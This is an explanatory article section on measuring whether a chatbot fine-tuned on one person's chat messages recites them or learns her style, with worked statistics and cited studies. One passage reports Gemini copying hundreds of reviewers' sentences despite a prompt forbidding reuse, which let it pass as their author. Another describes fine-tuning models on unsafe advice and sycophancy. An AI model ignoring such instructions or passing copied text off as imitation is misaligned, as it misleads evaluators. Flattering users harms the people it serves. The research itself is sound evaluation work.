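Decoding settings had an even larger effect than model size. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cut the share of new ten-token sequences from 93% to 71%. McCoy and colleagues had already found that settings which make text more novel also tend to make it worse. They measured quality by how well another model could predict the text. So if two fine-tuned models are tested at different temperatures, any difference in copying may come only from the temperature.

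Nora's log can have the same contamination problem. If she pasted one party invitation into twelve chats, a random split will put some copies in the training set and others among the held-out replies. The held-out text will then contain long matches with the training set, and a model that recites her messages will look normal by comparison. Keeping each conversation on one side of the split and using later months as held-out text both help. Removing pasted messages from both sets also helps, but removing everything she has said twice would delete her catchphrases from the baseline and make a model that accurately imitates her style appear to be reciting.

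### What testers use now

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 still compare outputs with held-out text, but with better search tools. *OLMoTrace* (2025) searches the full training data of the OLMo models, several trillion tokens, and highlights word-for-word matches in a typical 450-token answer within about 4.5 seconds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes its method. For each word of the answer, the program finds the longest stretch starting there that also appears in the training data, then discards any match that lies inside a longer one. A log of 10,000 words does not require these tools, because an ordinary computer can check every sequence in it almost instantly.

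Another approach, used in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025), compares meanings. It converts passages into lists of numbers that are close together when the passages mean similar things, finds the training passage nearest to each output, and divides its similarity score by the median score for held-out human text. A result of 1 means the output is as close to the training data as human writing usually is. The small SmolLM models scored about 1 when they continued an existing document and higher when they had no document to continue. This fits Barmina and colleagues' results, which suggest that an empty prompt is a poor stand-in for conversation.

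For a personal chatbot, this method could reveal recycled advice, but it doesn't measure parroting. It would probably place "you can always resell it in spring" close to the van line, although the two share almost no words. Davydov and colleagues designed the score to be insensitive to style, and they warn against using it to identify memorised text. Their shortest passages were also 50 tokens long, several times the length of one of Nora's replies.

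High novelty on any of these measures isn't a sign of quality, because a model of Nora that produced scrambled nonsense would pass every copying test in this section. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions in short pieces of fiction by people and models. An expression counted as creative if it was original, made sense and suited its context. For the quarter of expressions with the most unusual word sequences, the writers did not find the expression creative in about 91% of their judgements.

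### Near-copies

Exact matching misses a copied line if a few words change. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense*, repeated an earlier completion test but counted any continuation with a BLEU score above 0.75 as memorised. In some conditions this doubled the number of texts identified as memorised. They chose 0.75 by looking at examples and caution that it can count too many cases or too few. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* used the same threshold four years later.

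Their threshold is probably too strict for chat. The near-copy of the van line scores only 0.35, though anyone who remembered the original would recognise it. Changing two words in a 100-word passage leaves most four-word sequences intact, but in a ten-word reply it can break nearly all of them. Edit distance handles short replies better, but it can also miss copies. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) accepted continuations of book passages within five edits of the original, and some obvious copies fell outside that limit because of punctuation and formatting. Nora's messages vary in the same ways, so a tester should remove punctuation and capitals before comparing them.

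In the same experiment, a few continuations closely matched a part of the book other than the one being tested. A tester therefore has to compare each output with the whole training set, even in a completion test. Otherwise, a model that answers the beehive question with a line Nora once said about the van could pass, because that line doesn't match her reply about the beehive.

Edit distance can also miss copies in longer texts. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) compared 100,000 outputs with a model's post-training data and found that edit distance, with a similarity cut-off of 0.9, missed copies that a reasonable reader would recognise. Exact searches have similar trouble when names are changed. When *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables, each new name broke a long match into short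 fragments that occurred in many other files. Friends' names and places could have the same effect in a chat log, so it helps to replace them all with a common marker before searching.

### Reused sentence patterns

To detect reused templates, a test has to compare grammatical patterns instead of words. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, labelled each word with its part of speech, such as noun or adjective, and searched for recurring sequences of four to eight labels. For example, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" have the same pattern, although they share only the word "a".

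In summaries of film reviews, 95% of the models' texts contained at least one recurring six-label pattern, compared with an average of 38% for human texts. Raising the temperature from 0.8 to 0.95 hardly changed the rate for OLMo, the only model tested at different temperatures. Of OLMo's patterns, 75% were among the most common ones in a sample of its pretraining data, compared with 34% of other sequences chosen at random. Many of a fine-tuned model's patterns may therefore have come from pretraining, and searching Nora's log alone will not show where they came from.

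In their version of the completion test, Shaib and colleagues gave OLMo the first 50 tokens of passages that occurred often in its training data and checked whether the continuation had the same parts of speech as the original. The parts of speech matched for 6.4% of passages, and the exact words matched for 5.3%. When only the parts of speech matched, the difference was often a new number or a synonym in an otherwise identical sentence.

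The van line and "honestly try it, worst case you give them back in june" start with the same nine labels, counting the comma, though they share no run of words longer than four. But there are only a few dozen labels, so many short patterns recur in anybody's writing, and Nora may use this one regularly. The fair comparison is therefore again between the model's rate and the rate in her held-out replies. A labelling program trained on edited prose may also mislabel some of her slang, though it should make similar mistakes in both sets.

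### Distance to the training set

All these measures require someone to choose a cut-off, such as eight words or a BLEU score of 0.75. Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, found a way to avoid this. For each output, the tester finds the nearest training example and records the distance. The tester does the same for each held-out example and then compares the two sets of distances:

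Δ = P(a random output is farther from the training set than a random held-out example)

If the model imitates the source perfectly, Δ is ½. A value well below ½ means the outputs are closer to the training examples than new text from the same source would be, which is how Meehan and colleagues define data-copying. Suppose a tester has 200 outputs from Nora's model and 100 of her held-out replies, and measures distance in word edits. Pairing each output with each reply gives 20,000 pairs. If the output is farther from the log than the reply is in 7,000 of them, Δ is 0.35. The Mann–Whitney test, the usual test for comparing ranks, gives a z-score of (7,000 − 10,000) / 708, or about −4.2, which would be very unlikely if the model matched Nora. Many short replies will tie at a distance of zero, and each tie should count as half a pair.

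An overall value of ½ does not prove that the model is faithful, because replies that are too close to the log could cancel out others that are too far from it. For example, the model might recite Nora's replies to plans but answer questions about trains in stiff prose unlike anything she writes. Meehan and colleagues found this pattern in a model that generates images of handwritten digits, with a z-score of −8.54 for one group of images and +3.30 for another. They therefore divide the examples into groups of similar ones and run the test within each. The calculation needs more than 20 examples of each kind per group, so 100 held-out replies would allow four groups at most.

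*Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) points out that copying can still go undetected if it does not follow the boundaries of the groups, and proposes a method that is certain to detect it given enough data. Both papers worked with images or artificial data. For text, the result depends on how distance is measured, so counting word edits and comparing meaning could give different results for the same model.

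The test also doesn't measure how often the model makes each kind of reply. If Nora asks a dry question in 20% of her replies and the model does so in 70%, but always in new words, the outputs may be no closer to the log than her own replies. Meehan and colleagues treat this as a separate fault and test for it by comparing the share of outputs in each group with the share of held-out examples.

### Why a match arises

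The reason for a match also matters. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) divided the texts that Pythia models had memorised into three kinds. They identified memorised texts using a completion test with a 32-token opening and a 32-token continuation.

- Recitation is the reproduction of a text that occurs at least six times in the training data, such as a software licence or a prayer.
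- Reconstruction is the completion of a predictable pattern, such as a repeated word or a series of rising numbers. A model can do this even if it has never seen the text.
- Recollection covers everything else, including text that the model saw only a few times.

Recitation made up most of the memorised text at every model size, but recollection grew fastest, from 4.5% of memorised text in the smallest model to 11.3% in the largest. Prashanth and colleagues could not fully explain why a model remembers some rare passages and not others. Many of their examples came from legal and religious texts, which may exist in slightly different versions.

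In Nora's case, reproducing "bold strategy" may be recitation because the phrase occurs in 20 replies. A reply of "no no no no no no no no" would be reconstruction. The van line occurs once, so reproducing it would be recollection, the kind of memorisation that can expose a private remark. The threshold of six does not apply directly because it is based on copies in the Pile, whereas fine-tuning for several epochs repeats every line in the log several times.

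### A worked test on Nora's model

Suppose a tester counts replies that share at least eight consecutive words with Nora's log. Eight words are about nine tokens, roughly the length at which accidental matches should become uncommon. Replies shorter than eight words cannot contain such a match, so the test leaves them out. Otherwise, a model that wrote longer messages than Nora would seem to copy more just because it had more chances to match.

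The 100 held-out replies are too few to compare match rates reliably. Suppose all of them were long enough to test, and one had a match, compared with seven of 100 outputs. If the true rates were equal, eight matches would still split at least this unevenly about 7% of the time. So the tester collects Nora's next 600 replies, removes pasted messages, and has the model answer the same incoming messages at temperature 1. Each set includes 400 replies of eight words or more.

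| | Replies tested | With an eight-word match | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora's held-out replies | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| The model's replies | 400 | 28 | 7% |

The difference is 6 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.07 × 0.93 / 400 + 0.01 × 0.99 / 400) ≈ 0.0137

or about 1.4 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 2.7 points, so the model's rate is probably between 3.3 and 8.7 points higher than Nora's. This calculation treats the replies as independent, but several may come from one conversation about the same subject. A safer margin comes from repeatedly drawing whole conversations at random, recalculating the difference each time, and seeing how much it varies.

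The tester then reads the 32 matches. The phrase "text me when you get home or else", which Nora wrote nine times in the training log, appears in all four of her matches and ten of the model's. The model uses it in 2.5% of these replies and Nora in 1%. The 1.5-point difference is within the margin of error of 1.8 points, so it could be due to chance. Even if it isn't, the line is recognisably Nora's.

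The model's other 18 matches come from lines that occur only once in the log. None of Nora's 400 new replies repeats such a line, so her true rate is probably below 0.75%. The model repeats one in 4.5% of its replies. Those 18 replies, rather than the catchphrase a friend would notice first, show that the model is parroting by the definition used here.

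## Testing whether the style carries over to new conversations

A model can pass a copying test without having learned anything about Nora. Before fine-tuning, it might answer the beehive question with "That sounds like a wonderful opportunity! Here are some things to consider", which shares almost nothing with her log. So a tester also needs to check whether the model's replies resemble Nora's (fit), and whether they still do in conversations unlike those in the log (transfer). The pretrained model is a useful control for both, because its scores measure how much of the resemblance was there before fine-tuning.

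### Rates of stylistic features

The simplest test of fit is to measure features such as lower-case openings, full stops, reply length and dry questions in response to plans, both in the model's replies and in Nora's held-out ones. Small differences can arise by chance. If the model and Nora both use a feature in 20% of replies and the tester has 600 replies from each, the measured rates will differ by up to 4.5 percentage points in 95% of tests.

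A model can match the average of a feature without matching the style. Nora's replies average ten words, but some have two and others thirty, so a model that always writes exactly ten words doesn't write like her. Features also have to appear in the right contexts, as catchphrases do.

The choice of features also affects the result of a test. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, had nine open models reply to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users. They trained a program to separate these replies from human ones using about twenty countable features. When the models had only a description of the user, hashtags and emojis were among the best clues on X. The versions that were hardest to detect also had examples of the user's replies. For these versions, hashtags and emojis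 mattered less, and average word length became the strongest clue on all three platforms. A tester who counted only hashtags and emojis would have overestimated the improvement.

Feature rates cannot detect recitation. A model that sends random lines from Nora's log will match her on nearly every count.

### Classifiers and catchphrases

A classifier can find differences that nobody thought to count. The tester trains it on labelled replies from Nora and the model, then measures how often it labels new ones correctly. If half the new replies come from each, 50% accuracy is no better than guessing.

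Pagan and colleagues used BERT, a small language model that researchers often adapt for classification, to detect replies written by other language models. When those models had only a description of the user, BERT's accuracy never fell below 85%. Adding example replies and relevant earlier posts made nearly all the models harder to detect. Adding fine-tuning as well made some assistant models harder to detect but several pretrained models easier to detect. The experiment doesn't show the effect of fine-tuning alone, because the fine-tuned models also had the examples in their prompts.

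A classifier can reach high accuracy by using trivial differences. *When Detection Fails* (2025) found that posts from fine-tuned models were easier to detect when @-mentions and links were left in. Low accuracy can also mislead, since a classifier with too few examples may miss an obvious difference.

Whether a classifier rewards catchphrases depends on whose replies it learned to tell apart. Suppose Nora writes "bold strategy" in 2% of her replies and other people write it in 0.01% of theirs. For a classifier that separates Nora from other people, the phrase is 200 times more likely to come from her, which adds ln 200, or about 5.3 nats, to the evidence that she wrote the reply. A model could get an excellent score by using the phrase in every reply. If the classifier instead separates Nora from a model that uses the phrase in 30% of replies, the phrase is 15 times more likely to come from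 the model, so overusing it lowers the model's score.

A tester should therefore train the classifier on the model's own replies. It also helps to replace each of Nora's best-known phrases with the same marker and test again. If a classifier that distinguishes Nora from other people then stops identifying the model's replies as hers, the resemblance came mostly from those phrases.

### Authorship verification

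Authorship verification is the task of determining whether two texts have the same author. A typical system turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its style, measures the distance between the lists, and classifies the texts as having the same author if the distance is below a threshold. These systems are trained on many authors, so Nora doesn't need a new classifier.

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, used this method on six chat models. They chose 100 Amazon reviewers, each with reviews similar enough to one another to pass as the work of one author. Each model received three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in total, and wrote a new review in a different product category. The models learned from the examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning on the reviewers. Gupta and Ishihara also counted the sentences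 in the new reviews that exactly matched the examples.

| Source of the text | Accepted as the same author | Exact sentence matches, by prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% | 690–743 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% | 11–17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% | 2–38 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 34–47 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0% | 2–3 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0% | 1–13 |
| The reviewers themselves | All, by selection | 58 |

Gemini imitated the reviewers best, but it was also the only model that copied from them more than they repeated themselves. One of the two prompts told the models not to reuse sentences or phrases, and Gemini still produced 690 matches with it. For example, it copied the whole sentence "And THAT is all that matters to me" from a reviewer. Verification without a copying test would have ranked Gemini far ahead of the other models because of this copying.

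Gupta and Ishihara also trained a classifier to identify which model, if any, had written a review. It correctly labelled more than 95% of the human reviews but fewer than 74% of Gemini's, which it most often misclassified as human. Its list of most useful words includes "don't" and "I've" twice each, probably because it treated straight and curly apostrophes as different characters. Some of its accuracy may therefore have come from typography.

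Most prompted imitations fail verification. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026), GPT-4o rewrote other people's texts in a target author's style, and the verification methods still detected the impersonation. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) combined verification with authorship attribution (choosing the writer from several candidates), measures of style and an AI detector. Using several tests reduces the influence of any one, but a sentence copied from the target author could pass all four.

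Verification is also harder to apply to chat. The Amazon reviews had about 700 words each, so a tester would have to join roughly 70 of Nora's replies to get a text of that length, which would hide when and how she takes turns. Nora's own variety also matters, because Gupta and Ishihara found that authors who wrote consistently were easier to imitate, while unusual authors were not reliably easier or harder. A tester should therefore compare the model's distance from Nora's messages with the distance between different samples of her own messages.

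### Comparing two distributions

A fine-tuned model's replies can all sound like Nora and still leave out half of what she does. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) introduces a measure that counts both this and writing things she would not as errors. It uses a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, groups similar texts into clusters, and compares the share of Nora's texts in each cluster with the share of the fine-tuned model's.

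Call Nora's shares P and the model's shares Q. The KL divergence of P from Q is infinite if the model never produces something that Nora does. To keep the result finite, MAUVE compares each of them with a mixture:

R = λP + (1 − λ)Q

Suppose there are two clusters, dry questions and everything else. Nora asks dry questions in 20% of her replies and the model never does. With λ = ½, dry questions make up 10% of the mixture. The error for what the model leaves out is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9), or about 0.04 nats. The error for what it produces too often is ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11. MAUVE repeats this calculation for every λ between 0 and 1. It converts each error to exp(−c × error), where c is a fixed scaling constant, then plots the two converted values against each other and takes the area under the curve. This area is 1 only if the two distributions are identical.

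The score doesn't reflect differences between replies in the same cluster. A reply with one "bold strategy" and a reply with two may fall in the same cluster, and then the overuse doesn't change the score. The lists of numbers also reflect subject matter, so the model and Nora need to answer the same messages. A model that draws lines at random from her log could still score close to 1 if the tester compares only the replies. Pillutla and colleagues included the opening text with each continuation, which at least makes it possible for a reply that doesn't fit its context to lower the score.

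They also used 5,000 generated texts per model. Nora has only 600 held-out replies, so with 100 clusters the average cluster would contain six of them, too few to estimate its share reliably.

### New topics and unusual requests

To test whether the style carries over to new topics, the tester can leave a whole topic out of the fine-tuning data. For example, the tester can remove every cooking conversation, then compare how well the model fits Nora's real cooking replies with how well it fits held-out replies on topics that were in the training data. A random split doesn't allow this comparison because it puts cooking conversations in both the training and test sets.

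The beehive question is harder to score because Nora has never discussed bees. A request for a wedding toast or an explanation of compound interest is harder still. The tester can check general habits, such as lower case and short messages, but needs people who know Nora to judge the rest. Some habits should change with the task, since she might well write a toast with capitals and full stops.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how behaviour on familiar topics relates to behaviour on new ones. They define a persona as a consistent pattern of behaviour that a short description can capture. They studied two personas, unsafe advice and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). They fine-tuned five assistant models with 7 to 14 billion weights on answers that showed one persona in one subject, such as medicine. They then asked 85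 to 396 questions per subject, covering that subject and others, and used another language model to judge whether each answer showed the persona.

The rates in the two subjects followed an approximate line:

Φ⁻¹(rate in new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in training subject)

The probit function, Φ⁻¹, converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. The intercept α and slope β describe how well the persona carries over. For example, if α is −1 and β is 0.5, a rate of 50% in the training subject corresponds to 16% in the new one, 84% to 31%, and 98% to 50%.

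For each of the 14 pairs of subjects in the main comparison, a single line fitted the results from all five models with an R² of at least 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. Predicting the results of a model left out of the fit was harder, with a median R² of 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice. OLMo's slope from extreme sports to medicine was only 0.16, while the other four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

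The learning rates in these runs ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻². Some models must have learned almost nothing and others a great deal, and such a wide range makes a high R² easier to get. The line may be less useful for choosing between two well-trained models.

Changing the learning rate, the number of epochs or the penalty on large weights mostly moved models along the same line. These changes could reduce the persona in new subjects, but mainly by weakening it in the training subject too. Low-rank fine-tuning gave about the same slope as full fine-tuning. Restricting training to a few layers had a larger effect on unsafe advice. From medicine to DIY, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference, and rates in new subjects were about the same as in the training subject.

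These results make it plausible that a trait of Nora's, such as answering plans with a dry question, could carry over from trains to bees. But the study did not measure wording or copying, and its target was simpler because it trained a persona. Nora's model should match how often she shows a trait in each kind of conversation, not show it as often as possible. If she asks dry questions in 20% of replies on any topic, a model that asks them in 60% of replies about trains and 20% about bees matches her only on bees, the new topic.

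### Staying in character

An unusual request can also push a model back to its original manner. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, tested this with 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic and nonchalant ones. They trained three assistant models, each with 4 to 8 billion weights, in two stages. The models first learned to prefer in-character answers to ordinary ones. Each model then generated descriptions of itself and conversations with itself, and was trained on that text.

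The test used 500 prompts from outside the training data and eight added instructions to drop any role-play and answer naturally. A classifier then predicted the persona from each answer. Averaged across the three models, its predictions were more successful after fine-tuning than when the researchers set the persona with a prompt alone or by changing the model's internal activations as it wrote.

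In another test, the original assistant answered the first message in its usual manner. The fine-tuned model then responded to "Tell me more" while that out-of-character answer was still in the conversation. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which combines missed and mistaken identifications on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
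| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The classifier had the same weakness as one that rewards catchphrases. Some steered answers were in character but so exaggerated that they stopped making sense, including a "sarcastic" reply about vaccines that became a long string of hyphenated words in capitals. A separate judge model rated the fully trained models more coherent than the steered ones in 78% to 94% of cases. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges may introduce bias and circularity, and recommend adding human raters.

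The equivalent test for Nora's model is to ask it to stop pretending and answer normally. Nora would probably reply in lower case.

### Echoing the conversation

A model can also sound like Nora because the conversation already contains her messages. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2026) studied convergence, the tendency of speakers to adopt each other's way of talking. They tested sixteen models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, covering eight sizes, each in a pretrained and an assistant version. The conversations came from film scripts, radio interviews and dialogues written for English learners. Each model read at least five turns and then took over one speaker's part, so the researchers could compare its replies with what that speaker had said.

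They measured similarity in length as

1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

where a and b are the lengths of a reply and the message before it. If a friend writes 20 words and Nora answers with 10, the score is 0.67. A model that answers with 18 scores 0.95, so it matches the friend more closely and Nora less.

Sixteen models and three collections gave 48 comparisons for each measure. The models matched the previous message's length significantly more closely than the human speaker did in 62.5% of comparisons, and reused more of its words in 79.2%. They reused more of its names and other proper nouns in 35.4%. Pretrained models usually matched the previous message more closely than assistants did, although assistants repeated more names.

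Some of this apparent convergence may have arisen because the largest pretrained Llama model used words such as "some" and "many" less often than people did, whether or not the previous message contained one. Most messages contained none, so the model often appeared to be matching them. The conversations were also scripted or structured, so the percentages may not apply to messages between friends.

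On most measures, the models' replies also resembled the earlier turns of the speaker they replaced more than those of the other speaker. Even a pretrained model could copy Nora's lower case from five of her real messages, so a tester who includes them in the conversation could wrongly attribute a fine-tuned model's lower case to fine-tuning. The tester should give the pretrained model the same conversations, and include some without any of her messages.

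If a friend writes "is this a bold strategy or what" and the model answers "bold strategy for sure", a search of the log would count the phrase as a match with the training set, although the model may only be repeating the friend. To check this, the tester can reword the friend's message without the phrase and generate 50 replies to each version. If "bold strategy" appears in 30 replies to the original and 2 to the reworded message, the friend's wording is the main cause. If it appears in about 30 replies to each, the model produces it without the friend's cue, and the tester should compare that rate with Nora's own.

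Long conversations can make a model repeat stock phrases more often because its own replies become part of its input. Using "bold strategy" once may make the model more likely to use it again. A useful test is to compare the first ten replies with the last ten in 50-reply conversations, then do the same with long conversations in Nora's log. Maiya and colleagues' follow-up test had only two turns, and Blevins and colleagues' conversations averaged between 9 and 18, so neither study shows whether a style lasts for 50 replies.

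### Many replies to one message

A single reply cannot show whether a model's replies lack variety. Nora's model might answer the beehive question with "ok so what happens if they just leave", which is a good reply, but less impressive if the model gives it 19 times out of 20.

One simple measure is how often two replies start with the same word. In the earlier example, Nora opens with "classic" in 40% of her replies to friends who are running late, and with each of six other words in 10%. The probability that two of her replies share an opening is therefore 0.4² + 6 × 0.1², or 22%. For a model that has learned these probabilities but runs at temperature 0.5, it is 54%. Twenty replies give 190 pairs to check, and the tester can also compare whole replies by measuring word overlap.

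The baseline must be chosen carefully because Nora never answers the same message twenty times. Her replies to "how was your weekend" describe different weekends, so they vary in content as well as style. The fairest comparison is to generate one model reply for each of those conversations and compare how much the two sets of replies vary. Generating repeated replies to a single message can then show whether the model has only one answer to it.

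Pagan and colleagues also generated 20 replies to each post, but they used a classifier to pick the most human-looking one. This typically lowered BERT's accuracy by a further 5 to 10 percentage points. It barely helped with Qwen, which suggests that Qwen's 20 replies to each post were much alike. The chosen replies were usually further in meaning from the user's real reply than those picked for similar meaning. This is a weak objection, because the user could have sent many other replies. Still, a tester who reports only the best of 20 replies is reporting ones that friends would rarely see.

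### Combining the results

The tester now knows how much the model copies compared with Nora's self-repetition baseline and how well it fits her style on topics kept out of training. Neither result has a natural cut-off for "high". Copying can count as high if it is clearly above her baseline, as in the eight-word test. Fit can count as high if the main feature rates are within the margin of error and a classifier trained on the model's own replies does little better than guessing.

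| | Low fit on new topics | High fit on new topics |
|---|---|---|
| **Low copying** | The model has not learned the style, or uses it only on familiar topics. Next, measure its fit on familiar topics and compare it with the pretrained model. | The model has probably learned the style. Next, generate many replies to one message and run long conversations to look for overused phrases. |
| **High copying** | The model is parroting and has not learned a style it can use elsewhere. Next, test versions saved earlier in training for both copying and fit. | The model may have learned the style and memorised lines as well, or the copied lines may account for the good fit. Next, remove the replies that match the log and measure fit again. |

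## Experiments on repeated training with small datasets

Training for many epochs raises the probability a model assigns to the exact words in its examples. It also reduces forgetting, because models tend to forget examples from early in training unless those examples are repeated, according to research that Xiong and colleagues review. In experiments with small, heavily repeated datasets, some models recited their training text, while others wrote better than before and rarely copied. Much of the difference comes from the prompts the researchers used.

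### When learning turns into reciting

For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent events and write about them in news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts, so that no model could have seen the text before. They then trained Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of about 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text. In their completion test, an output counted only if it exactly matched a document's last 50 tokens.

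Before training, the models completed almost none of the documents. With more epochs, they completed more of the training documents exactly, but still almost none of the held-out documents. The loss on held-out documents first fell and then rose, so the models learned something useful before they overfitted. For their later experiments, Kirchenbauer and colleagues stopped training well short of five epochs, before the strongest models had memorised all the endings.

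Some of that useful learning probably concerned style. The held-out loss also fell when the held-out documents described events absent from the training set, though not quite as much. One model improved on multiple-choice questions about events outside its training data, but slightly less than on questions about events in that data. Kirchenbauer and colleagues could not separate the effect of learning facts from the effect of learning what the documents were generally like.

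A footnote in the paper describes a setup closer to Nora's, in which invented documents made up 50% or 100% of the training text. The models seemed to go straight to verbatim memorisation, with no visible period of useful learning. Fine-tuning on Nora's log alone corresponds to the 100% case. The footnote gives no figures, and a lower learning rate might have changed the result, but the finding is a reason to save versions of the model very early in training. Mixing in other text also spreads the repetition out. If Nora's replies make up 5% of each batch, showing the model every reply fifteen times takes twenty times as many updates as training on her replies alone.

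### Turning memorisation up without adding epochs

More epochs mean more updates as well as more repetition, which makes it hard to tell what causes any change in the output. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, kept the data and the number of updates fixed and changed the loss instead:

L = (1 − α) × L_standard + α × L_sharpened

The setting α runs from 0 to 1. The sharpened loss first applies a temperature of 0.1 to the model's probabilities, which raises each one to the tenth power and rescales the results. If the model gives the correct training token a probability of 0.4 and the only alternative 0.6, the standard loss is 0.92 and the sharpened loss is 4.07. If the correct token already has 0.6, the standard loss is 0.51 and the sharpened loss is only 0.02. The sharpened loss therefore mainly trains the model to make the training token its most likely prediction. Zhang and Emami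 describe it as strengthening predictions the model is already confident about, but by their own formula, it strengthens a token with a clear lead less than the standard loss does.

They added 50 questions with answers from each of five benchmarks to the training text and repeated them. As α rose, the models answered more of these questions correctly, while their accuracy on unseen questions hardly changed. To measure variety, they sampled ten continuations of each of eight prompts and calculated the similarity of each pair:

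similarity = distinct tokens in both continuations / distinct tokens in either

The average rose from 0.372 at α = 0 to 0.528 at α = 1. For two replies with ten distinct tokens each, this is an increase from about 5.4 shared tokens to 6.9.

This is weak evidence that memorisation makes a chatbot repetitive, because there were only eight prompts and one was "The capital of France is", where similar answers are an improvement. The paper's perplexity measure is also hard to interpret. The gap in perplexity between unseen and seen text shrank from 5.70 to 0.58 as α rose. Zhang and Emami count this as stronger memorisation, but memorising the seen text would normally widen the gap.

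The result also conflicts with Klypa and Cherednichenko's earlier finding that GEM made a model's answers more varied than standard training did. At α = 1, the loss is the same as GEM apart from a constant factor and the choice of temperature. The two experiments used different models, data and prompts, and it isn't clear which of these explains the conflict.

### Hyperfitting

In their hyperfitting study, Carlsson and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models for 20 epochs on 2,000 passages of fiction, each 256 tokens long. They updated all the weights with a very low learning rate of one millionth, and the training loss fell almost to zero.

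The repeated training made the models much worse by the usual measure, perplexity on unseen texts. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, perplexity rose from 13.1 to 103, an increase in loss from about 2.6 to 4.6 nats per token. Most people would have stopped the training long before that point.

The researchers then had each model continue 300 texts, 100 each from Wikipedia, fiction and BBC News, after reading the first 32 tokens. They collected three human comparisons of each continuation with the original text. The table shows how often people preferred the model's version or found it equally good, for texts with a total length of 256 tokens. In the last column, a program stopped the model from copying longer stretches of the training data.

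| Model | Original, greedy | Original, sampling | Hyperfitted, greedy | Hyperfitted, greedy, copying blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion weights | 4.9% | 21.1% | 34.3% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | 17.1% | 35.6% | 45.2% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 25.6% | 38.5% | 42.9% | 41.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 34.4% | not tested | 52.4% | not tested |

With greedy decoding, the original models often repeated themselves. One continuation of a cricketer's biography kept repeating the same sentence about his batting average. Hyperfitting mostly stopped this repetition, and it also outperformed sampling from the original models.

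However, the advantage over sampling depended on length. At 128 tokens, the hyperfitted versions of DeepSeek and the smaller Llama scored 49.4% and 50.1%, while the originals scored 50.0% and 50.5% with sampling. Nora's replies average about 11 tokens, which is usually too short for a loop to develop, so the main benefit of hyperfitting may not apply to her chatbot.

### How much hyperfitted models copied

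The hyperfitted models sometimes recited memorised text, but long matches were rare. Matches longer than 10 tokens appeared in under 2% of their texts, and the average longest match was 5.5 to 5.8 tokens, compared with 4.0 to 4.5 for the original models. The longest single matches were 15 tokens for TinyLlama, 37 for Llama and 40 for DeepSeek, while no original model had a match longer than 9 tokens.

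To block copying, a program checked the last five tokens after every step. If that sequence occurred anywhere in the training data, the program stopped the model from continuing it once the current word was complete. This cut the longest match to 8 tokens and changed the human ratings by less than two percentage points, so the good ratings did not depend on copied passages. The same program would be a problem in Nora's case because it would also cut off "text me when you get home or else", a line she actually repeats.

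Copying was more common when the prompt resembled the training data. The next table gives the share of outputs with a match of more than five tokens, before and after hyperfitting on fiction.

| Model | Fiction prompts | Wikipedia prompts | News prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 29% → 89% | 11% → 45% | 14% → 47% |
| DeepSeek | 63% → 89% | 18% → 5% | 27% → 30% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 38% → 85% | 4% → 4% | 8% → 29% |

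Many matches this short are ordinary phrases, so the original models produced them too. Still, the increase on fiction prompts is large, and these prompts are the best comparison for Nora's model because it will mostly receive the kind of message it saw in training. Carlsson and colleagues did not report a baseline from other human-written stories.

The 2% figure is also a poor guide to how often a hyperfitted model would repeat Nora's lines, because it could copy many of her replies in full without exceeding 10 tokens.

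These results don't contradict *FictionalQA*. At a training loss of 0.01 nats per token, for example, a model has about a 61% chance of reproducing a given 50-token ending when sampling, so hyperfitted models should do very well on that paper's completion test. But Carlsson and colleagues prompted them with new texts, which rarely led into a memorised passage. Nora's friends will send both new messages and ones very like those in the log, so her model needs both tests.

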